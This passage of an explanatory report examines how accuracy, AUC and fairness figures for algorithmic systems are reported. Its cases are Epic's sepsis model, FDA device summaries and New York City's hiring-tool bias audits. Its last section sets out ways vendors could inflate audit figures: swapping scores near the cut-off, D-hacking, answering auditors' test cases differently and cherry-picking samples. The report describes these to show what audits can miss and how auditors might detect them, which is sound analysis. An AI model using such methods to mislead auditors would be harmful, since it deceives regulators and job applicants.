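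At the operating cut-off, a score of 6 or more, the model raised alerts for 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Only 12% of the alerts were correct. These counts imply an accuracy of about 80%, while a system that never raised an alert would have been 93% accurate.

Much of the gap in AUC came from what each side counted as sepsis and when. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing records and dated the onset from when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official one and dropped scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two sides had defined sepsis differently. A reader who saw only the AUC could not have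 known how either side defined sepsis or which scores it included.

The university's article also shows how easily people misread AUC. It describes the tool as sorting patients correctly 63% of the time. The 63% is the share of pairs, one patient with sepsis and one without, in which the tool gives the patient with sepsis the higher score, not the share of individual patients it classifies correctly.

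Later tests supported the lower figure. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 sites and got an AUC of 0.65, with individual sites between 0.54 and 0.72. Epic's figure for its end-of-life model was also too high (0.89, against an outside estimate of 0.76), but its figure of 0.80 for a model that predicts patients' deterioration nearly matched the outside estimate of 0.79.

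Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version at four health systems, each of which had tuned it to its own patients. It did better than the old version at all four. To compare the two versions, the researchers set each health system's cut-off so that recall was 60%.

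| Health system | AUC | Stays with sepsis | Precision | Cut-off needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 13% | 14 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 6.4% | 26% | 29 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 25% | 37 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 20% | 35 |

MetroHealth has the highest AUC, but a larger share of Oregon's alerts are correct because sepsis is more than three times as common there. The cut-offs vary so much that a hospital can't safely use another hospital's cut-off. A score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan and nowhere else in the table.

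### One model, two AUCs

The sepsis model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so an analyst has to decide whether to judge it by patient or by prediction. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did both for 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The AUC was 0.86 by patient and 0.62 by prediction.

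The usual method judges by patient, using the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who develop it and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. It therefore doesn't count false alarms that come earlier in the stay of a patient who later develops sepsis. Judging by prediction means checking each hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse experiences when an alert appears. At Epic's suggested starting cut-off of 25, there were about six false alerts for every correct one by patient and 24 by prediction.

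Tuttle and colleagues think the patient-level figure is biased upwards, but they don't claim the prediction-level figure is simply right, since it depends on the time window the analyst chooses. The gap was narrower in Wong and colleagues' study, where AUCs by prediction ranged from 0.75 to 0.86 with a four-hour window. Still, a vendor could truthfully publish either figure as "the AUC".

### Equal AUC, unequal errors

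A developer might report AUC separately for each group to show that a model works equally well for all of them. Suppose half of group A and half of group B would do a job well. In A, these good candidates score 55 on average and the others score 45. In B, the averages are 53 and 43. All four sets of scores have a standard deviation of 10. The AUC is 0.76 in both groups, because in each the good candidates score ten points higher on average than the others.

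If an employer interviews people who score above 60, 31% of good candidates in group A get an interview, compared with 24% in group B. A group's AUC compares its members only with one another, so it can't show that the whole group scores two points lower.

This happens with the sepsis model too. Tuttle and colleagues split patients by age and applied the cut-off of 25 to all of them.

| Age | AUC | Recall | Patients without sepsis who trigger an alert |
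|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.87 | 35% | 0.8% |
| 34–69 | 0.86 | 59% | 8.9% |
| Over 69 | 0.75 | 67% | 32.2% |

The first two groups have almost the same AUC, but the model misses 65% of sepsis cases in the younger group and 41% in the older. Only 54 patients in the younger group had sepsis, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for the difference. The oldest patients have the lowest AUC and the highest recall, so someone who ranked the groups by AUC would conclude that the model works best for the young, even though it misses most of their sepsis cases.

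The difference in recall between age groups isn't necessarily a defect. Sepsis is ten times as common in the oldest group as in the youngest, so a sensible model gives young patients lower scores, and fewer of them reach any fixed cut-off. A hospital might accept this or use a lower cut-off for young patients, but it can't make that choice if it sees only AUCs. Recall differed much less by sex and race.

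### What summaries of medical devices contain

Many public summaries of AI medical devices lack even a single overall measure of performance. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the 903 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed by August 2024. Of the 505 with a reported clinical study, 36% had a reported sensitivity (recall), 35% a specificity (the share of healthy people the device correctly clears), and only 16% an AUC. A few devices had a high AUC but very low sensitivity or specificity, which a reader of the AUC alone would miss.

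Reporting doesn't seem to have improved much for newer devices. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that both sensitivity and specificity were reported for 49 of the 168 devices cleared in 2024 (29%).

A high accuracy or AUC doesn't show that a device helps patients, since doctors may ignore a correct alert or have no effective treatment to offer. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* covers every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025 and reports that three had been tested on patient outcomes.

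### The case for one headline figure

*The Misuse of AUC* (2023) criticised the measure's use in high-stakes predictions. *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (Baker, Bosch and colleagues, 2024) replied that most of the criticisms apply to any measure used carelessly. Someone who has to choose the best of 20 models needs a single number to sort them by, because different measures usually rank different models first. AUC is a reasonable choice because random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on any data, whereas giving everyone the same prediction can be 25% or 99% accurate, depending on the data. A model that works across many cut-offs may also perform better when the population changes.

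Van Calster and colleagues likewise reject the charge that AUC is misleading for rare events, since it correctly measures how well a model separates two kinds of people. Both groups also reject a universal pass mark, such as 0.7. They disagree about the partial AUC, which covers only part of the curve. Baker and colleagues think it is useful when only some cut-offs matter. Van Calster and colleagues see no sound basis for choosing which part to use, and prefer to add separate information about calibration and the consequences of errors.

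These arguments apply better to a developer comparing models on the same data than to a member of the public comparing two companies' reports. Sepsis AUCs from two hospitals, or from two ways of counting alerts, can't be compared directly, even though an AUC of 0.5 means guessing in both.

For the public, the stronger argument for required figures is that they are hard to leave out. Most summaries of medical devices omit the AUC and sensitivity, while all eight platforms gave overall accuracy, precision and recall once a template required them. The choice of figures also matters. If the template had required only accuracy, YouTube would have reported 98.9%, and nobody would have seen its recall of 0.15%.

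## What published bias audits report and leave out

DCWP keeps no public register of the bias audits that employers post on their websites, so anyone who wants to compare audits has to find them on those sites. Two research teams did this, and their results look contradictory. More than half of the audits in one collection contained an impact ratio below 0.8, while almost none of the ratios in the other collection were that low.

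### How researchers found the audits

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, looked for every audit published between July 2023, when the city's rule took effect, and early November 2024. Several of them work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation that argues for stronger audits. They searched careers pages, job descriptions, privacy policies and auditors' websites, and when they found one audit by a firm, they looked for others by the same firm. After hundreds of hours they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each giving one tool's results for one position. Another report disappeared from its website before they saved a copy.

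For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants that the employer uses an automated hiring tool. Often they found neither, after clicking through 17 to 19 pages on average. The list of employers included some already known to have posted an audit, so the share with a report (5%) is probably higher than among similar employers in general.

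### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Gerchick and colleagues report that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues analysed 13 different reports, in which nine of 386 ratios (2.3%) were below 0.8, although they also state that 96% were above the threshold, which would leave 4%.

Most of the difference could come from one study counting audits and the other counting ratios. A full audit has 23 ratios, and one low ratio is enough to put it among the 53%. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, 42% of audits would contain at least one. If the chance were 4%, 61% would. The ratios in an audit aren't independent, because the same applicants appear in several categories, but the calculation shows that both findings can be true.

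Neither figure is the share of tools that discriminate. In Gerchick and colleagues' collection, every low ratio came from a breakdown by race or by race and sex combined, and none from sex alone. Chance would produce this pattern because some of the combined categories are tiny, but so would real racial disparities. In 41% of the breakdowns with low ratios, a group of non-White applicants had a rate less than four-fifths of the rate for White applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern.

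### Ratios above 1

No impact ratio can exceed 1 under the city's definition, yet 54% of the audits, about 63 of them, reported at least one ratio above 1. All but one of these seem to be audits by DCI Consulting Group of tools from HireVue, which sells assessments of traits such as adaptability. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted audits of this kind. DCI combined data in a way that sometimes left the group with the highest rate out of the denominator.

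DCI produced only about a fifth of the 44 reports, so roughly nine reports must have supplied more than half of the 116 audits. The 54% therefore reflects DCI's method more than general practice among auditors. DCI's audits may also strongly influence the other percentages.

The remaining audit, posted by the data company ZoomInfo, apparently took the highest rate only among groups with more than 2% of the applicants. If 1,000 people applied and a group of ten had the highest selection rate, 70%, that rule would exclude the group's rate because the group made up only 1% of applicants.

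| Group's selection rate | Ratio if groups under 2% can't set the denominator | Ratio if any group can |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (ten people) | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 45% | 0.90 | 0.64 |

ZoomInfo's method is a reasonable reading of the rule, which lets auditors exclude small groups from the calculation. It also keeps a chance result in a tiny group from changing everyone else's ratio. But two auditors with the same data could publish ratios of 0.90 and 0.64 for the same group, and a reader would have to check the denominators to explain the difference.

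Some tables also contained selection rates that did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. Rounding explains only some of these cases.

### How far missing labels could move a ratio

In 83% of the audits, the auditor reported that some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Several audits had this information for fewer than half of their applicants. The ratios leave out people whose race or sex is unknown, so Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much including them could change the results.

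If x applicants have no label, and a group has n labelled members of whom s were selected, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

Both the lower and upper figures for a group's selection rate assume that all the unlabelled people belong to that group. The lower figure assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper figure assumes that it selected them all. Dividing each figure by the highest group's published selection rate gives a range for the group's impact ratio.

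Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men (50%) and 90 of 200 women (45%), and another 60 applicants have no recorded sex. The published ratio for women is 0.90. If all 60 are women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate falls to 90/260 (35%) and the ratio to 0.69. If the tool selected them instead, the rate rises to 150/260 (58%) and the ratio to 1.15.

Gerchick and colleagues also tried a milder assumption, that the unlabelled applicants have the same mix of groups as the labelled ones. In the example, a third of the unlabelled applicants, or 20, would then be women.

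| Assumption | Lowest ratio for women | Highest ratio for women |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 are women | 0.69 | 1.15 |
| 20 are women | 0.82 | 1.00 |

Across the published audits, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 under the extreme assumption and 28% under the milder one. The published data can't rule out values that low, but these percentages don't estimate how many ratios are actually below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the missing people probably don't all belong to one group, but they also doubt that missing applicants resemble the other applicants.

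The milder calculation isn't the worst case either, because it keeps the men's rate at 50%. If the other 40 unlabelled applicants were men and the tool selected all of them, the men's rate would be 240/440, or 55%, and the women's ratio could be as low as 0.75.

The range is almost uninformative for very small groups. If a group has four labelled members, three of whom were selected, and 500 other people have no label, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 99.8%.

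The tool has also processed the people whose sex or race is unknown, so an auditor can use their selection rate to narrow the range. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing this rate. If the tool selected 30 of the 60 in the example, the women's ratio must lie between 0.73 and 1.12 instead of 0.69 and 1.15. The improvement is modest because the auditor still doesn't know which of the 60 are women. But if their selection rate is far from everyone else's, readers can see that the people without labels differ from the rest.

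### Random scores and guessed labels

Of the 44 reports, 75% used historical data, 16% used test data, and 9% didn't make clear which they used. In a 2024 audit of a tool from the recruitment company Landed, the test scores came from a Python random-number function. Because these scores had no connection with the tool, every group had the same expected scoring rate, and in a large enough sample all the ratios would be close to 1 even if the tool were badly biased.

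The rule's broad definition of test data might allow random numbers, but the statute, New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), requires a bias audit to include testing the tool to assess its disparate impact, and random numbers don't test the tool.

Another audit covered an image-analysis tool from HackerRank, which runs coding tests. In the test data, every group had the same selection rate. A further problem is that HackerRank's tools look for cheating, so "selection" is the bad outcome. If such a tool flags 5% of one group and 4% of another, the city's formula gives the first group a ratio of 1.00 and the second 0.80, and a reader would probably think the second group was worse off. Gerchick and colleagues left these tools out of their analysis of ratios.

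Auditors have also used guessed demographic data. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other practitioners, held between July and December 2023. Some said auditors often infer sex, race or ethnicity from names, although the city prohibits it. One described a client that had no data on gender and assumed an even split because the US population is about half male and half female.

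Assigning applicants' sex at random can hide any disparity. Suppose a tool selects 300 of 600 men (50%) and 140 of 400 women (35%), a ratio of 0.70. If someone labels half of the 1,000 applicants male and half female at random, each group will contain about 220 of the 440 selected people. Both rates will be about 44%, and the ratio will be close to 1.00.

### The groups that drop out

Gerchick and colleagues found that the option to leave out categories below 2% of the data often removes Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander, American Indian and Alaska Native applicants. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted 20% of all ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups.

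The auditing company Eticas.ai compared the 2% limit with census data in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. Native American women and men each make up 0.11% of New York City's population, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women and men 0.02% each, and women and men of two or more races 1.83% and 1.57% respectively. If an audit's applicants matched the city's population, the auditor could therefore omit six of the 14 combined categories and two of the seven race/ethnicity categories, a total of eight of the 23 ratios.

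Because the limit is a percentage, it can also exclude groups large enough to measure. In an audit of 50,000 such applicants, women of two or more races would number about 915. The auditor could estimate their selection rate to within a few percentage points but could still omit their ratio.

Eticas wants the city to abolish the exclusion. This would restore groups with hundreds of members, but also groups with two or three, whose rates mean little. A minimum number of people would separate these cases better than a minimum percentage.

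Some audits leave out more than the rule permits. Holistic AI's audit for the property company Lendlease reported no impact ratios by race or ethnicity, according to Wright and colleagues. Gerchick and colleagues describe a vendor that published no group sizes, so readers could not judge how reliable its ratios were.

### Duplicated and overwritten reports

When several employers publish the same favourable ratio for the same tool, the matching figures may not be independent evidence. Gerchick and colleagues found several cases in which such figures probably came from a single analysis, which they call "silent duplicates". For example, the reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted about HireVue's tools seem to share some results. This could be legitimate, since employers may pool their data. But the reports didn't explain the overlap, and readers often couldn't tell how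 much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

Comparisons over time are just as difficult. Of 25 reports from 2023, the researchers could match only 13 with a 2024 version. An employer without a 2024 report may have stopped using the tool, failed to renew the audit or removed the page. Other employers posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, so the earlier figures were available only to people who had saved them.

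Even a matched pair of audits may not show a trend. Some of the 2024 audits apparently covered the same data period as the previous year's, some used newer data, and some mixed old and new. The researchers could not find the date when the employer first used the tool in 86% of audits, or the job it was for in 62%. They also lacked version numbers that would show whether the tool had changed. If a group's ratio rises from 0.78 to 0.86, the vendor may have improved the model, or a new employer with different applicants may have joined the pool.

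### When employers decide whether the law covers them

Wright and colleagues stress that their 5% figure isn't a compliance rate. When no audit can be found on an employer's website, the employer may not use such a tool, or may give the score too little weight for the law to apply. It may also be waiting for an auditor, have hidden the report in an obscure part of the site, or be breaking the law. Outsiders can't distinguish these cases, which the paper calls "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that completed the researchers' survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The published audits therefore can't show how common hiring tools are in New York, or how many of them have low ratios.

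Published audits are probably not a random sample of all audits. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and 40 of those audits contain a low ratio. If half of the other 60 employers publish their audits, but only one in ten of these 40 do, the public will see 30 audits without a low ratio and four with one. About 88% of published audits will then have no low ratio, compared with 60% of all audits.

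There is some evidence that employers withhold audits with poor results. Wright and colleagues report that several audit providers interviewed by Groves and colleagues said clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. The interviewees also thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. One employer took its report down before the Cornell search began, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, though the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York.

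However, many employers do publish low ratios, as Gerchick and colleagues' 53% figure shows. Some organisations also publish audits when they don't have to. Several vendors have posted them although the law binds only employers, and one employer posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

### What auditors, vendors and employers say

Publishing a result can be riskier for employers than hiding it. The maximum fine under Local Law 144 is $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 a year for one violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 would be useful evidence for the plaintiff. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may therefore advise clients that not publishing is safer. Federal agencies have since become less likely to bring such cases, but private plaintiffs still can.

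Some employers responded by changing their practices. One told the Cornell team that it had stopped using its tools for New York jobs but still used them elsewhere. This complies with the law, but nobody knows whether the people who took over the screening treat applicants more equally, because no law requires an audit of human recruiters.

Vendors hold much of the data, but the law puts no duty on them. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors were reluctant to share sensitive data or reveal how their products work, and that non-disclosure agreements got in the way. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get the data. In public comments on the city's rules, vendors and hiring platforms called the law too broad and too burdensome, and one platform wanted internal teams allowed to do the audits.

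Auditors also described clients who resisted the results. Some clients at first said they must have sent the wrong data. Others had never collected data on gender or ethnicity and took this to mean that their tools could not be biased. One interviewee said that a bad-faith auditor could easily pick rows of data that give excellent results.

The auditors disagreed about their role. Some sell advice on fixing problems along with the audit, while others think an independent auditor should only assess. Most approved of the law's aims but thought it ineffective, and one compared it to a first pancake, which always turns out badly but makes the later ones better.

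Eticas points out that auditors depend on data from the companies they audit. It suggests that regulators check the data in a small random sample of audits by having the tools run again with the developer and auditor present. That would deter dishonest reporting without requiring the city to repeat every audit.

Some published reports make claims that their figures can't support. Gerchick and colleagues describe a dashboard that marked every result green although the audit used only test data. BABL AI said Eightfold's matching model had "passed" audits in which most applicants had no demographic labels, and the researchers found no published audit that the firm described as failed. An honest auditor could have the same public record if its clients don't publish failed audits.

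### Enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, called DCWP's enforcement of the law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

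*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, gives a fuller account. They work for DCI, which sells audits under the law and benefits if employers take it seriously. They report that the possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, data and methods, and where companies had posted the results. One company may account for several violations, so the 17 possible violations don't show what share of the 32 companies may have broken the law.

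The 32 companies came from Cornell and ACLU lists of employers that had already published an audit, so the comparison shows that DCWP overlooked problems in published audits, but not how many employers failed to publish a required one. In these cases, DCWP neither used its formal workbook for such reviews nor consulted the city's technology office, though it could have.

DCWP relies mainly on complaints, and it received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, three quarters of the calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Many applicants also never learn that a model scored them, or that the employer should have published an audit.

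In its reply, DCWP said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources for a more active approach. The low number of complaints is weak evidence for the first claim, given how many test calls were misdirected. DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training, checks that employers renew their audits each year, and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why so few people complain, to look for violations without first receiving a complaint, or to fully investigate all the violations the Comptroller had listed.

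The department's general approach has since changed. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November briefing from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It names algorithmic decision-making as an early priority and advises companies to list the automated employment decision tools they use. Most of the other priorities concern prices, fees and subscriptions, so the extra capacity may not go to hiring audits.

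New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees.

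## How a model or a report can be adjusted to produce a good figure

Suppose a draft audit gives a vendor's tool an impact ratio of 0.67. The vendor could build a fairer model, but it might improve the published figure just as much by moving a few people across the median, testing the tool on a different sample or presenting the output in another form.

### Exchanging 22 pairs of scores

In this example, 500 people are from group A and 500 are from group B. Their scores follow bell curves with means of 52.5 and 47.5 and a standard deviation of 10, so Cohen's d is 0.5. The combined median is 50. About 299 members of A and 201 members of B score above it, so B's impact ratio is 201/299, or 0.67.

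The vendor then swaps the scores within 22 pairs of people, each pairing a member of A just above the median with a member of B just below it. The top half still has 500 people, but 277 are now from A and 223 from B, so the ratio is 223/277, or 0.805. With 21 pairs it would have been 0.799.

These 44 people are all within about 1.1 points of the median, so nobody's score changes by more than about 2.3 points. The gap between the groups' means shrinks from 5.0 points to 4.9.

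| Cut-off | Share of all applicants selected | B's ratio before | B's ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63.2 | 10% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 57.0 | 25% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 51.1 | 46% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 50.0 (median) | 50% | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 48.9 | 54% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

An employer who interviews the top 10% still gets 71 people from A and 29 from B. The exchange improves the ratio only in a narrow band around the cut-off that New York's rule uses. An auditor with the individual scores would notice this crude version, because no member of A would have a score between 50 and 51.1, but the published summary would show only the rates and the ratio.

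### Why employers can't rescore people by group

The US *Civil Rights Act of 1991* barred employers from changing applicants' test scores, or setting different cut-offs for them, because of their race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Before then, public employment offices had reported results on a federal aptitude test as percentiles within each applicant's own racial group. This practice, called race norming, gives every group the same selection rate at every cut-off. The exchange of 22 pairs has a similar effect at a single cut-off. Applying a cut-off of 51.1 to A and 48.9 to B would have the same effect on the top half, but the Act also prohibits separate cut-offs of this kind.

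The Act also gives employers a reason to look for a different model, because workers can win a disparate impact case if their employer refuses to adopt a suitable alternative. An employer may therefore have to replace a model, but can't alter its scores by race or sex instead.

A developer usually has many models to choose from. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that when a model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate model with less impact almost always exists. One model may give more weight to years of experience and another to test results, so an applicant who scores 51 on the first model may score 49 on the second. Among a few hundred such models, one may happen to put 22 more members of B and 22 fewer members of A in the top half.

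If the developer chooses that model, the audit figure is 0.805, the same as after the exchange. This time the same formula applies to everyone, and nobody's score depends on their group. However, the developer looked at group results when choosing the model, and the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion objects to rules that push employers to make decisions with race in mind. Courts may have to decide how far an employer can take group results into account.

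The choice can benefit applicants, and Black, Koepke and colleagues think companies should have a duty to search for such models. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* notes that regulators have at times encouraged these searches. But a developer who sorts models by their ratio at the median won't necessarily end up with one that also does well for the top 10%.

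### D-hacking

A model can also look fairer than it is because the developer tried many models and reported the luckiest result. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) named this "discrimination-hacking" after p-hacking, in which researchers rerun an analysis until a result looks statistically significant.

A developer normally divides the data at random, trains a model on one part and measures the disparity on the other. If the disparity is too large, the developer changes a setting or divides the data again and repeats the test until a model passes, then reports that result. Part of the improvement comes from the particular people in the test sample and disappears when the model scores new applicants.

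Suppose ten candidate models each have a true impact ratio of 0.75, selecting 50% of men and 37.5% of women. The developer tests each one on a separate sample of 200 men and 200 women. Each model has about a 29% chance of a measured ratio of 0.8 or more, so the chance that at least one of the ten reaches 0.8 is about 97%. The highest measured ratio will typically be about 0.9, but that model's ratio in use will still be 0.75.

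Black and colleagues demonstrated the problem using 2,754 records of Boston mortgage applications. They trained four types of model on each of ten random divisions of the data to give men and women equal rates of positive predictions. The table shows the gap between the two rates, both averaged over all ten divisions and for the division on which logistic regression, a standard statistical model, looked best.

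| Type of model | Average gap | Gap on the chosen division |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Decision tree | 10.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Random forest | 9.5 points | 10.9 points |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 points | 8.4 points |

Logistic regression has by far the largest average gap, but someone who saw only the last column would choose it as the fairest. Its accuracy was about 92% in both cases, so accuracy did not reveal the difference in the gap. On a smaller German credit dataset, the gap for logistic regression averaged 9.2 points but was 0.8 on its best division. That test sample had only 200 people, so chance could easily move the gap by several points.

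The researchers then trained and tested the models on applications from the county that includes Boston and applied them to a more rural area nearby. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7 to 30.6 points, while its accuracy improved from 82% to 92%. In a similar test, they trained models to predict income in California and applied them in Tennessee. The gap widened for all four types of model in both tests, and the model that looked fairest at first did not remain the fairest in either test.

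The researchers picked the flattering division on purpose, so their experiments show how D-hacking could work, not how often companies do it. Their datasets are also small. A vendor with millions of records has less random variation to exploit, although its gains can still disappear when the population changes. This may have happened in real hiring with the models that pymetrics built to avoid adverse impact, which then produced it for some positions. Nobody has shown that pymetrics picked lucky samples.

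Searching for a fairer model can still work, though. *The Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* acknowledges that a gain on one fixed dataset may not carry over to a new population, but also reports search strategies that need little computation and produce gains that do carry over. Testing the chosen model on data that wasn't used to choose it helps show whether its gain will last. Black and colleagues suggest that developers record every test they run and commit in advance to a method, and that regulators test models on populations the developer hasn't seen.

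### Giving the auditor different answers

New York audits mostly use records of past applicants. In other audits, the auditor chooses test cases, sends them to the model and examines the answers. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should have at least this kind of access, because the auditor can then attribute the results to the model itself. But a company that recognises the auditor's cases can answer them differently from other cases.

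It needs to change very few answers. For a yes/no model, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, show that the minimum is

(true gap in selection rates − largest gap allowed) × number of people in the smaller group.

With 200 people in each group, a company can hide one percentage point of disparity by changing two answers out of 400. Hiding ten points takes 20 changes. If the smaller group has only 40 of the 400 people, hiding ten points takes only four changes, so an audit with few minority applicants is easier to fake as well as less reliable.

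The auditor can include some cases whose real answers are already known, perhaps because someone submitted them earlier as an ordinary user. If the company can't recognise these cases, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − m/n)^k,

where m is the number of changed answers, n the number of cases and k the number of known ones. With 20 known cases among 400, the auditor has a 64% chance of catching 20 changes, but only a 10% chance of catching two.

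*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) measured how much disparity a company could hide from an auditor who compares its model's answers with labelled data. The tests used US census records, with employment as the outcome, and photographs of celebrities. The company could conceal gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, usually the model's whole disparity, by applying ordinary bias-correction methods only to the auditor's cases.

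Labelled data helps only if the company doesn't know what is in it. If the data is public, the company can choose answers that look both fair and accurate. Private data worked better, but even with up to 5,000 cases the hidden gap shrank to zero in only one of four experiments, where the model had to tell whether a person was smiling. On harder tasks, honest models make more mistakes, so manipulated answers are harder to distinguish from errors.

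Godinot and colleagues propose that the company answer a much larger set of cases than the auditor will check, and that the auditor use a cryptographic technique to retrieve some of the answers without revealing which. A company that wants to look fair then has to change answers throughout the larger set, which makes it more likely to be caught.

A company can still change the model after the audit. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much the gap between groups could grow without contradicting any answer the auditor had seen. Suppose a model selects 250 of 500 people in each group, so there is no gap in selection rates. To favour A, the company could later select the 250 rejected members of A and reject the 250 selected members of B. It could not change the decision for anyone the auditor had checked. If the auditor checked 100 of these 500 people, the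 gap could still grow to 80 percentage points, and if the auditor checked 400, to 20 points.

This is a worst case, in which the company can change any decision. When the researchers limited the company to two common types of model, the gap grew less, but larger audits didn't remove the problem. An ordinary update can have the same effect even if the company doesn't intend to deceive anyone. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies how to audit models that their owners keep changing.

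### Choosing who is in the sample

A company that supplies its own records can improve its figure by choosing which records to send, without changing any answers. Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, tried to build samples that looked fair and also resembled the full data closely enough to pass seven statistical tests. In one dataset the true impact ratio was 0.67. The best sample that escaped detection had a ratio of 0.95 when it contained 10% of the records and 0.84 when it contained 20%.

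Samples with a ratio of at least 0.8 passed all the tests in three of the seven datasets. In the other four, where the true ratios were between 0.30 and 0.45, no undetected sample had a ratio above 0.54. So the method can hide a moderate disparity more easily than a severe one. The exception was a bank fraud dataset, where a sample with a perfect ratio of 1.00 went undetected although the true ratio was 0.35. Only about 1% of its cases had a positive outcome, so adding or removing a few of them had a large effect.

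The researchers assumed that the company knew which tests it would face and that a supervisor had the full data for comparison, which nobody routinely has in New York. They recommend large samples that the company doesn't select.

### Choices that leave the model alone

Choices about the data and the method, which appear in the last two sections of an audit's small print, can also improve a figure. Any of the options in the table could be chosen honestly. The cut-off and score-band examples use the 500 members of A and 500 of B from the start of this section.

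| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Period | A full year: ratio 0.80 | The best of its four quarters: typically about 0.94 |
| Data pool | The employer's own 400 applicants: 0.67 | The same people plus 4,000 from employers with a ratio of 0.95: 0.92 |
| Cut-off | "Recommended" means above 60: 0.47 | "Recommended" means above 40: 0.86 |
| Score bands | Ten-point bands starting at 49 and 59: 0.49 | Ten-point bands starting at 41 and 51: 0.65 |
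| Comparison group | The highest rate in the "culture fit" example: four ratios below 0.8 | The White rate: none below 0.8 |

The figures for the period assume 100 people per group in each quarter and the same true ratio all year, so the best quarter is better only by chance. An employer might have a good reason to report one quarter, such as a new version of the model. But Gerchick and colleagues found that some New York audits don't state the period, so readers can't ask why the employer chose it.

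Score bands matter because, under New York's rule, only people who score above the median count. If everyone from 49 to 59 gets the same score, the median falls in that band and only people above 59 count. If the bands start at 41 and 51 instead, the median falls in the lower band and everyone at 51 or above counts. A vendor could choose either set because it looks tidier on a screen.

New York's rule fixes the comparison group and, for scoring tools, the cut-off. A vendor has more control over the result if its tool sorts people into "recommended" and "not recommended", because the auditor then calculates selection rates at a cut-off that the vendor chose. If employers go on to interview only the highest-scoring recommended people, a lenient cut-off produces a good ratio that is weak evidence of who gets an interview.

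An employer can also avoid publishing a figure by deciding that it gives the score too little weight for the law to apply. *Auditing Work* points out that two employers could use the same model and reach different conclusions about whether the law applies.

### Schools near the pass mark

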